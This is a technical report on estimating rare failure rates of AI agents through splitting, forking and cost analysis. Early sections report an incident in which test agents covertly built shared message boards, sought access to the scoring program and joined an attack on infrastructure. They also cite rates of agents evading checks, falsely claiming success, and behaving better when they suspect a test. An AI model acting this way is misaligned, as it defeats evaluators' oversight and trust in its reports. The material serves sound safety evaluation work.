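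The closest thing to a repeat was accidental. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the package repository, which erased the messages on an earlier board. Testing resumed the next day, and by the night of 8 July the agents had built two new boards, the second started by an agent that did not know about the first. This suggests that the boards were not a fluke under those conditions. But testing started fresh rather than from a restored state, and OpenAI had trained the main model while agents were already using such a board.

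The incident also shows a problem with restoring one agent alone. Some containers reset during the test, which returned the agents' memory to an earlier point but left their messages on the board. One agent then found messages of its own that it did not remember sending. Forks could also cause trouble by finding each other. In July, agents with identical tasks formed teams, and forks of one snapshot always have identical tasks. If forks run side by side and share a package repository, they may fail in ways that the original agent never would have.

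When agents share a channel, the best approach is to treat the group as the system under test. The tester saves every agent and shared service at once, scores the group by, for example, how many agents have found the channel, and forks the whole group together. METR says that most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even at 1 million tokens per agent, one run of 1,200 agents would use 1.2 billion tokens. Smaller groups use fewer tokens, but a group of 50 may never include the agent that starts a board. A tester can instead isolate the agents and estimate a rate for isolated agents only, but must then check that the isolation holds. In July it did not.

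### Differences between the test and real use

Even a perfect estimate applies only to the tasks, tools and model version tested. Transluce applied the same judge to two collections of real coding sessions, the public SWE-chat dataset and its own staff's work. It found severe evasion of checks in 1.9% of 4,990 public sessions and 0.0% of 3,671 of its own, and severely misleading claims of success in 1.8% and 0.1%, respectively. The users, tasks and mix of models all differed, so it is unclear which of these mattered. Still, a company that tests an agent on its own engineers' work could underestimate the rate among its customers more than tenfold. If a product's sessions were an even mix of the two kinds, about 1% would contain severe evasion.

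The software around the model can have an even larger effect. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with the production agent program and system prompt instead of the simpler prompts used in research tests. OpenAI gives few details and has an interest in the result, but the finding suggests that the lower rate may not apply when a developer builds a different program around the same model.

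The length of the run also affects failure rates. OpenAI gave its agents different amounts of reasoning, in some cases far more than its products allow, and agents given more were more likely to join the message board. A tester who cuts runs short to save compute may therefore miss failures that appear only after long effort. Failure rates change between model versions too, as the rate of calculator hacking did between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

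A tester can deal with much of this by drawing tasks from recent real use, as Williams and colleagues did, and running them with the production software and limits. If real tasks are unavailable, the tester can estimate a failure rate for each type of task and weight it by that type's share of use. Any error in the share of a dangerous type then carries over in full to the overall estimate.

### Agents that recognise a test

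Some differences between test and use arise because the agent notices the test. In July, the agents knew that they were taking ExploitGym and had read the paper describing it. They concluded that a model would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained each answer, although OpenAI had not set up such a check. METR found that 97 of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour wanted information about the scoring program or access to it, though the investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely. An agent working for a customer has no scoring program to cheat, so in this case recognising the test probably made the agents behave worse than they would in ordinary use.

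For most safety tests, underestimating the failure rate is the greater worry, since an agent may behave well because it suspects it is being watched. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether it was being tested, it suspected a test in 98.9% of conversations from ordinary evaluations and 5.4% of real ones. Suppose a model had these suspicions equally often without being asked, and never misbehaved when it did. It could then fail in only 1.1% of test conversations but 94.6% of real ones, and the measured failure rate would be about 86 times too low. This is a worst case, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, or may not change its behaviour.

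Starting from real conversations removes most of the cues that a run is a test, and it is the best available way to address the problem for chat. But a low average rate of suspicion over all conversations is weak evidence about the states that splitting forks. A near miss may look staged, with a password in an open file and a live database one command away. Suppose an agent suspects a test in 5% of all runs but in 90% of those that reach the last level, and never fails when it suspects one. The estimate would then be about ten times too low, despite the low average.

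Resuming a run can give the model cues that an uninterrupted run would not. A model may treat text it did not write differently from its own, but this is less of a problem for splitting than for runs resumed from human-written solutions or conversations that another model started, because each fork continues from the agent's own text. The agent may still detect the restore from a jump in the clock or a closed connection.

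A tester can check at each level whether the saved states look like tests and whether this affects the agent. For the first check, a model can classify the saved states, mixed with similar states from real use, as test or real. For the second, the tester can fork the same saved states twice, once unchanged and once with suspicious details, such as a server named "test-db", replaced, and compare how often the two sets reach the next level. If the rates differ, either the agent is reacting to the signs of a test or the change has altered the task itself. If the rates agree, the tester has ruled out only the cues they replaced.

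## Checking the estimates against known failure rates

An agent can violate a method's assumptions without any sign in the estimate, so a tester has to try the method on failures whose rate is already known. These rates can come from direct counts, calculation, failures the tester plants, or later use.

### Where a known rate can come from

The simplest reference is a count from naive Monte Carlo on a system that can feasibly be run millions or billions of times. This requires no assumptions about how failures arise, but the count gets noisy at the rates where other methods become useful. For example, Wu and Hilton ran 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs through small language models to count how often each token was the model's top choice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reused these counts. They calculate that a token with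 a rate of one in a billion appears about four times in such a sample, so the reference has a relative error of about 48%.

Choosing test cases by a noisy reference rate biases the comparison. Parulekar and Liu kept tokens whose reference rate was at least one in a billion, which takes five occurrences. A token whose true rate is half that threshold still gets in about 7% of the time, and its reference rate is then at least 2.3 times too high, so a perfect method would seem to underestimate it.

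The tester can calculate the probability of some events, such as those in the walk on a line or the single-token events of Yang and colleagues. This works for rates too low to measure by counting, but only when the events are simple. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that constructing events that are realistic, rare and verifiable is a research topic of its own.

A planted failure suits agents best because it works with real tools and long runs. For example, the tester might set up a mock backup server that has no backup in 1 run in 1,000. The check covers only failures like the planted one, and it works only if the method has to find that failure. Wang and colleagues made their jailbreaks rare by multiplying by an assumed share of attackers, so their method never had to find a rare attacker. Where the failure is planted also matters, because steering a model does not make a server lose its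 backups more often. A failure planted in the server can therefore test splitting but not activation steering.

Only failure counts from real use cover the tasks that users bring, as in OpenAI's comparison of its forecasts with ChatGPT traffic. These counts are not available until after release, and developers hope the gravest failures never happen often enough to estimate their rate precisely. Even with five failures, the relative error is about 45%.

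### A loss that can score an estimate of zero

Parulekar and Liu found faults in how Wu and Hilton scored estimates against known rates. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, q/p − ln(q/p) − 1, where q is the true rate and p the estimate. This loss is infinite when the estimate is zero, and importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. To get around this, Wu and Hilton passed each method's estimates through a formula whose constants they had fitted to known rates, which nobody would have when estimating a real failure. Parulekar and Liu also corrected a bug in the public code for one of the methods, which had made its results look worse than they should.

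Their replacement is

loss = q^(α − 2) × ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at zero, and α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5 it penalizes both equally, and at α = 2 it is the Itakura–Saito loss apart from ε. The table gives the loss for some errors when ε is negligible.

| Estimate | Cost at α = 1.5 | Cost at α = 2 |
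|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |

The penalty for errors like these hardly depends on how rare the event is, but the penalty for an estimate of zero does. With the ε that Parulekar and Liu used at α = 1.5, the penalty for a zero is about 3,400 if the true rate is 1 in 100,000 but only 30 if it is 1 in a billion. They acknowledge that the score of a method that often returns zero therefore depends heavily on ε.

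### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu also propose GA-AMLS, an estimator that works on a model's activations (its internal representations) instead of on text. It estimates the probability that a chosen token is the model's top choice for a random input.

1. Run 65,536 inputs through the model, record the 512 numbers that its last layer computes for each, and rescale them to have similar spreads.
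2. Assume that each number independently follows a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavy tails.
3. Start 2,000 samples from the recorded activations. Score each by the target token's logit minus the highest other logit.
4. Set a level that about 40% of the samples exceed, multiply the running estimate by the share above it, and replace the other samples with copies of those that passed.
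5. Change every sample in 900 small random steps that follow the assumed distribution, and reject any step that falls below the level.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the level reaches zero, where the target token becomes the top choice.

Although the name refers to splitting, this is a form of subset simulation, since it changes finished samples and forks nothing.

An ideal version of the procedure gives unbiased estimates for the distribution it samples from. Here that is an assumed distribution, which can differ greatly in the tails from the activations that real inputs produce. A number drawn from the assumed Student-t curve exceeds 6 about 1 time in 1,100, while one drawn from a normal curve does so about 1 time in a billion. The 65,536 recorded inputs can show which curve fits better for events as rare as about 1 in 65,000, but the target events are all rarer. Some extreme activations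 may also be impossible to produce with any text.

Parulekar and Liu tested how much the assumed curve matters on 12 tokens with one kind of input, called hex. With a normal curve, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. With the Student-t curve used in the main experiments, one estimate was that far off, and with an even heavier-tailed curve, none were. But they had no way to know in advance which curve was right.

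Repeating the estimate does not reveal this error, because the method gives nearly the same wrong answer each time. Over five runs on the same token, the estimates typically had a standard deviation of 0.1 orders of magnitude or less, while the standard deviation of the error across tokens was 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude.

### How the cost model changes the ranking

The strongest competing method was Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), by Wu and Hilton. It splits each recorded activation into a part that is relevant to the target token and a remainder, then combines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. It tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. The table gives the average loss over 2,048 cases per model, with true rates between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000.

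| Model | QLD, α = 1.5 | GA-AMLS, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 2 | GA-AMLS, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 67 | 17 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 54 | 51 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 47 | 28 | 857 | 4,547 |

When overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, GA-AMLS performs clearly better than QLD on two models and slightly better on the third. When underestimates are penalized more, QLD performs better on all three because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu conclude that testers should choose a method based on how the estimate will be used, and that a method that tends to overestimate may be preferable for auditing catastrophic risks.

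The ranking of the methods also depends on the rate. Among tokens with rates above about 5 in 10 million, QLD had the lower loss in the two larger models even at α = 1.5. Checking only these more common tokens would therefore have led to a different choice of method than checking only the rarest.

These averages are weak evidence of whether either method is accurate. If a tester ignored the model and guessed 1 in 10 million for every token, no guess would be off by more than a factor of 100. The loss at α = 1.5 would then be at most 16.2 per token, which is below both methods' averages for all three models. This guess relies on the range of true rates, which a tester would not know in practice. But the comparison shows that a few estimates that are wrong by many orders of magnitude dominate the averages, even if the typical estimate is good.

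### What to report over repeated runs

The mean of many estimates can be misleading too. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* reports 6 million repetitions of adaptive splitting on a simulated particle that rarely crosses from one low-energy region to another. With one progress score, the mean estimate was 1.3 in 10 billion, but leaving out the 1,000 highest estimates made it 14 times lower. A tester who made 100 repetitions would have less than a 2% chance of getting any of those 1,000, and would probably conclude that the method was biased. With a better score, leaving out the 1,000 highest estimates lowered the mean by only about a quarter.

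Even with a perfect progress score, estimates can be far too low when there are few runs, which is likely with expensive agents. Suppose a tester uses adaptive splitting with ten runs, replaces one run at a time, and the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000. About 70% of the estimates will be too low, and about 6% will be more than ten times too low.

A fuller report would include the following measures. The table applies them to the earlier example, in which a tester saves ten snapshots when an administrator session opens, and 1% of the runs that reach that point have read an outdated note and believed it. The table assumes enough forks to measure each snapshot's failure rate exactly.

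| Measure over many repetitions | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean estimate divided by the true rate | 1 |
| Share of estimates that are zero | 0% |
| Share of estimates that are too low | 90% |
| Error at the 95th percentile, in orders of magnitude | 1.7 |
| Share of 95% intervals, calculated from the forks, that contain the true rate | 0% |

The method looks flawless by the first two measures. The error in orders of magnitude is |log10(estimate/true rate)|, so an error of 1.7 means the estimate is off by a factor of about 50. This error is infinite when the estimate is zero, so the results must also include the share of estimates that are zero.

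The last measure is called *coverage*, and it should be close to 95%. It can be lower even in classical problems. In the experiments of *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021), coverage for one kind of 95% interval fell from about 93% to 89% as the event became rarer, then rose to about 95%. Coverage for another kind fell to 86% in one setting. A method with good coverage at one failure rate may therefore have poor coverage at another.

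A tester needs about 64 repetitions for an 80% chance of distinguishing 86% coverage from 95%. Five repetitions give almost no information about coverage, since there would be a 47% chance that all five intervals contain the true rate even if coverage were only 86%.

If the estimator is unbiased, a small relative error limits the chance of a large miss, even without a coverage test. A bound in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) implies that an estimate with a relative error of 10% has at most a 4% chance of being off by more than half the true rate. At a relative error of 160%, as in the best toxic-story results of Liu and colleagues, the bound guarantees nothing. Using the bound also requires knowing the true relative error, which testers usually underestimate when they run too few repetitions.

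### A test for agents

Testing a method for estimating agent failure rates requires an agent that takes little compute to run, a failure that a program can detect, and a way to set the failure rate. Suppose an agent tidies a small database and sometimes deletes a table. When the agent first asks about backups, a mock server randomly sets whether one exists. A run fails if the agent deletes the table when there is no backup. Let s be the chance that the backup is missing and f the share of those runs that fail. The overall failure rate is then exactly s × f, because a run with a backup cannot fail.

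1. Set s to 1 and run the agent 1,000 times to measure f. If f is 10%, its relative error is about 9%.
2. Set s to 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, which gives failure rates of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000.
3. Run the agent 10,000 times at the first rate and 100,000 times at the second. Each should produce about 100 failures. If the counts disagree with s × f, the plant is not working as intended.
4. Tune the method at the first rate only, then fix its settings and apply it at all three rates. Repeat it at least 64 times per rate, each time with new starting runs and new random seeds.
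5. Compare the estimates with s × f at each rate, using the measures above.

At the third rate, the tester relies on s × f because counting 100 failures directly would take a million runs. Parulekar and Liu also tuned GA-AMLS on more common events, with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, to avoid using the rare reference rates in tuning.

Testing at several rates matters because errors compound over the levels. In experiments on adaptive splitting, one version mishandled tied scores. Its estimate was about half the true rate when that rate was 3.6 in 10,000, but 86 times too low when it was 1.2 in 10 billion. A tester who saw only the first result might have considered the error tolerable.

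The same environment can test whether a method misses certain failures. The tester can hide the missing backup from the progress score, or add a maintenance script that deletes the table without passing the usual levels. Testing importance sampling with a steered model requires a failure that is rare because of the agent's own choices. The tester can adjust the system prompt until the agent deletes the table without checking at about each of the first two rates, and confirm these by direct counts. Prompt wording can't set the rate exactly, as s can, so at the third rate the tester needs either a million runs or the probability that the model gives to the delete command, averaged over ordinary runs.

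### Which parts published studies have covered

| Study | What it tested | Lowest known rate | Source of the known rate | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Højmark and colleagues | Agents with tools | 1 in 100 | 100 full runs per task | One estimate per task, with an interval |
| Williams and colleagues | Single chat replies | Below 1 in 10,000 | Later counts from real use | One forecast per behaviour |
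| Liu and colleagues | Stories of 20 new tokens | 1.2 in 100,000 | About a million direct samples | 40, with the spread and the share of zeros |
| Yang and colleagues | Texts of up to 50 tokens | 4 in a billion | Calculated token probabilities | Error at the 95th percentile |
| Parulekar and Liu | Single tokens | One in a billion | 4.3 billion direct samples | Five on a subset of tokens |

No published study appears to have checked a splitting estimate for an agent with tools against a known rate below 1 in 100. The study with agents covered only common events, and the studies of rare events used short outputs. Højmark and colleagues came closest to the proposed test, since their milestone method is a form of splitting.

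A proof can replace part of such a check. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that their rule for milestone tests certifies an unsafe agent at most a chosen fraction of the time, such as 2.5%. The proof depends on their transport assumption, which a simulated environment could partly test. The tester would measure the pass rate at each milestone from prepared states and again in full runs from the start, then check whether any kind of history makes the rate higher in the full runs.

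## Compute cost compared with independent runs

Papers mostly report gains as reductions in the number of samples, but a fair comparison also has to include the compute per sample, which can differ greatly between methods. In the walk on a line, splitting needed about 2,700 times fewer runs than naive Monte Carlo but only about 590 times fewer steps.

### Variance multiplied by cost

Suppose one run uses c units of compute on average and gives an estimate with variance V. A compute budget of C allows C/c runs, and their average has variance Vc/C. At any budget, the method with the smaller product V × c gives the more precise estimate. Glasserman and colleagues call this product the work-normalized variance and trace it back at least to Hammersley and Handscomb (1964). It is valid only for comparing unbiased estimators, since a method that always returned zero would have no variance and would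 appear best whatever the true value.

The compute for an agent run includes reading and writing the model's tokens, running the judge and any model that computes the progress score, and taking and restoring snapshots. A tester has to add the compute for one-off work, such as running a pilot or training a proposal, separately because it doesn't grow with the number of runs.

Leaving out overhead can change a cost comparison substantially. Glasserman and colleagues gave two versions of splitting the same 500 seconds of computing time, one that cut off runs that had fallen far behind and one that didn't. The cutoff reduced the error margin from 22% to 12%, a reduction that would otherwise take about 3.4 times as much computing time. If they had counted simulated steps instead, the advantage would have appeared to be 4.4 times, because the version with the cutoff spent more of its time copying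 states and switching between processes.

The number of samples can understate the compute even more. The activation-space method of Parulekar and Liu keeps only 2,000 samples, but it changes each one 900 times at every level. Estimating a probability of 1 in 10 million takes about 18 levels, or about 32 million evaluations. Each evaluation takes much less compute than a full pass through the model, so the method can still be worthwhile.

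Liu and colleagues also measure the gains from Weighted Ensemble by the number of texts. Their best gain on the toxic stories was 2.16-fold, and each text is as long as in direct sampling, so the method saves compute only if scoring and redrawing add less than 116% to the compute for each text. They found that Weighted Ensemble took less time than the methods that train a proposal, but this doesn't show that it takes less time than direct sampling.

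### The best number of forks

Suppose a tester starts runs from the beginning and forks each one m times if it reaches a near miss. Let r be the chance that a run reaches it, c0 the average compute used by an ordinary run and c1 the average compute used by a fork. The starting runs also continue to the end, so the tester can see failures that bypass the near miss. A starting run and its forks together use c0 + r m c1 on average.

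A starting run contributes zero to the estimate if it never reaches the near miss, and otherwise the share of its forks that fail. The variance of this contribution is

B + W/m.

B is the variance between starting runs, which comes from whether they reach the near miss and how dangerous it is when they do. W is the variance within forks, meaning the chance variation in how a fork from a given snapshot ends, averaged over all starting runs. More forks reduce only the second term. Multiplying variance by cost gives

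(B + W/m)(c0 + r m c1) = B c0 + W r c1 + B r c1 m + W c0/m.

Only the last two terms depend on m. One rises with m and the other falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

m* = √(W c0 / (B r c1)).

The formula gives more forks when starting runs take a lot of compute, when near misses are rare, and when the outcome depends mostly on chance after the snapshot. It gives fewer when the outcome depends more on which snapshot is forked.

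For example, if r is 1% and every near miss leads to failure with probability q = 2%, the failure rate is 2 in 10,000. B is then r q² − (r q)², or 3.96 in a million, and W is r q (1 − q), or 196 in a million. If a fork takes as much compute as an ordinary run, the best number of forks is about 70 per near miss. For a relative error of 10%, the tester needs about 16,900 starting runs, about 169 of which reach a near miss, and 11,800 forks. The total compute equals that of 28,700 ordinary runs. Naive Monte Carlo would take 500,000 runs, about 17 times as many.

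The gain depends on the near misses being alike. The next table compares three cases with the same r and the same overall failure rate. A gain below 1 means forking is worse than independent runs.

| Forks per near miss | Gain if every near miss fails 2% of the time | Gain if 10% of near misses fail 20% of the time and the rest never | Gain if 2% of near misses always fail and the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
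| 10 | 7.7 | 3.2 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 12.1 | 3.5 | 0.83 |
| 70 | 17.4 | 2.8 | 0.59 |
| 140 | 15.5 | 2.0 | 0.42 |
| 700 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 0.13 |

In the last column, the outcome is already settled when the tester takes the snapshot. All forks of a snapshot end the same way, so W is zero and the extra forks use compute without adding information. Forking still helps somewhat in the middle case, but the best number of forks there is 20.

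The table also shows that m doesn't have to be exact. When all near misses are alike, using 35 or 140 forks instead of 70 loses only about a tenth of the gain.

### Skipping the opening and learning about the failure

Forking can save compute in two ways, which people often confuse. A fork skips the part of the run before the snapshot, so it may use less compute than a full run. A fork from a near miss is also much more likely to fail, so it gives more information about the rare event. In the example, a fork used as much compute as a full run, so skipping the opening saved nothing and the whole factor of 17 came from making failures more common.

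Suppose the tester forks every run at its midpoint, when all runs are still equally likely to fail. If both halves use the same amount of compute, forking saves at most half the compute per ending, whatever the failure rate. The rise in failures per token that DIVERT achieved in the telecom conversations came mostly from this kind of saving, which would be no larger for a failure that happens once in 100,000 runs.

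The two savings combine when failure comes late in a long run. If a fork uses a tenth of the compute of an ordinary run, the gain in the example rises from 17 to 34. It can't go much above 50 even if forks use no compute, because the tester still needs 10,000 starting runs to get the 100 or so near misses required for a 10% error. With forks that use no compute, the gain is about 1/q, where q is the chance that a near miss leads to failure, so splitting can at best double the efficiency when q is one half.

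When forks cost as much as ordinary runs and all near misses are alike, the best gain is roughly

1/(√r + √q)².

For a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, splitting at one near miss can therefore reduce compute by a factor of at most about 80, when r and q are both near 0.3%. In the earlier administrator-rights example, r was 1% and q was 0.1%, so the largest reduction is about 58-fold, with some 320 forks per snapshot. At 426,000 tokens per run, the tokens needed for a 10% error would fall from about 4 trillion to about 74 billion. That is still a large test, and reducing it further takes more levels.

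### Reading the context again

An agent's model processes its whole context before each step, so a late fork starts with a lot of text to process. Software that runs language models can usually store the results of this processing and reuse them when the next request begins with the same text. The compute a fork needs depends heavily on whether this reuse works after a restore.

Suppose that an agent takes 31 steps, that each step adds the same amount of text, and that processing reused text takes a tenth as much compute as processing new text. A fork that repeats only the last three steps then takes about 15% of the compute of a full run if it can reuse the earlier context, and about 48% if it has to process that context again from the beginning. In the first example, the gain over naive Monte Carlo would be a factor of about 31 with reuse and 23 without it.

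All forks of a snapshot begin with the same context, so the model can process it once and the tester can start them together. Stored contexts usually expire, so if the tester waits hours before forking, the model has to process each context again.

The judge can also cost more than the fork. In the same example, reading the complete transcript at full price costs nearly three times as much as generating the last three steps. A judge model can reuse the computation for the shared opening if its prompt puts the transcript before the instructions. A program that checks the database directly costs almost nothing.

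### Snapshots and long recoveries

Planarian takes snapshots while the agent waits for its model, which keeps the added time between 1% and 3%. In the same tests, Guo and colleagues found that full copies added 20% to the completion time of system-administration tasks and 59% to that of build and configuration tasks. In a search that made two model calls between snapshots, full copies were only 9% slower than Planarian because most of the copying overlapped with the model's work, though less of it would overlap with a faster model.

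In the example, a tester who forks at one near miss needs a snapshot in only 1 run in 100, so even slow snapshots add little overhead. Adaptive splitting needs far more snapshots. If saving every run after every step added 59% to the compute for each starting run, the gain would fall from 17 to 13.

RESTART is one unbiased way to stop forks that fall back, and *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* describes others. In one of them, when a run falls back to a lower level, the tester might stop it with probability 2/3 and triple its weight if it survives. For an agent, the tester could do this when a fork closes its administrator session without causing harm. In a model of two queues, this method and related ones made splitting about three times as efficient. Some variants reduced the variance slightly further but took slightly more work, so they were about as efficient.

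### Waiting for a stage to finish

With fixed effort, the tester cannot start a stage until every run in the previous stage has ended. If run lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of ten minutes, the slowest of 1,000 runs takes about 75 minutes. Seven such stages take almost nine hours, compared with 75 minutes for 1,000 independent runs in parallel. The waiting uses no tokens, but machines reserved for the test would be idle most of the time.

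Fixed splitting avoids the wait, because a run can fork as soon as it reaches a level, but it needs a pilot.

### What a pilot costs

Glasserman and colleagues measured how much errors in a pilot matter, using the queue whose server is sometimes unavailable and the same computing time for every setting. If the pilot underestimates the chance of passing each level by 19%, the tester makes 23% too many forks per arrival. For an event with a probability of about 2 in 10^15, this increased the error margin from 5.9% to 12%. For an event with a probability of about 5 in 10^30, with twice as many levels, it increased the margin from 12% to 107%, and getting back to 12% would take about 80 times as much computing time.

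When there is only one near miss, the pilot's more important purpose is to show whether the snapshots differ in how likely they are to lead to failure. If it forks 100 near misses 70 times each, about 140 forks will fail in each of the table's three cases. Those failures will come from about 76 snapshots if every near miss is equally dangerous, about 10 in the middle case, and about 2 if the outcome is already settled when the snapshot is taken.

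When r is 1%, this pilot takes 10,000 starting runs and 7,000 forks. Adding it to the main test raises the total from 28,700 runs to 45,700, and the gain over naive Monte Carlo falls from 17-fold to 11-fold. A smaller pilot that found only ten near misses would take fewer runs, but those ten would often include none of the dangerous kind.

Training a proposal model takes more compute. Iterative Unalignment used 38,400 outputs. If training took that many agent runs, naive Monte Carlo would reach a 10% error with the same compute at any failure rate above about 1 in 400. The tester would also have to retrain the model for each kind of failure and probably for each new version of the agent.

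### When to use independent runs

Independent runs are better for fairly common failures. At a failure rate of 1 in 100, splitting at a single near-miss level reduces compute by less than a factor of three even under ideal conditions, and pilot runs could easily use up that saving. About 10,000 independent runs give an estimate with a 10% relative error, and they need no snapshots and can be spread across as many machines as the tester has.

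Independent runs are also better when the tester wants to measure many kinds of failure, because the same runs can be used for all of them. Suppose ten failures each have their own near miss, with the same r and q as in the example. The tester can share the starting runs but must fork separately for each failure, so the gain from branching falls from 17 to about 5. With fifty failures it falls to 1.4, before counting any pilot.

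The same advice applies if the tester can't restore the agent's state reliably, or if the available progress score predicts failure poorly. In the queueing example where the obvious score was incomplete, splitting could give a larger variance than not splitting.

A tester who is unsure whether forking will help can begin with ordinary runs, save those that reach a plausible near miss, and fork a few of them as a pilot. If the forks don't help, the tester can still count failures in the ordinary runs as usual. In the example with 70 forks, the starting runs use 59% of the compute, so even a full test in which forking gained nothing would waste only 41%.
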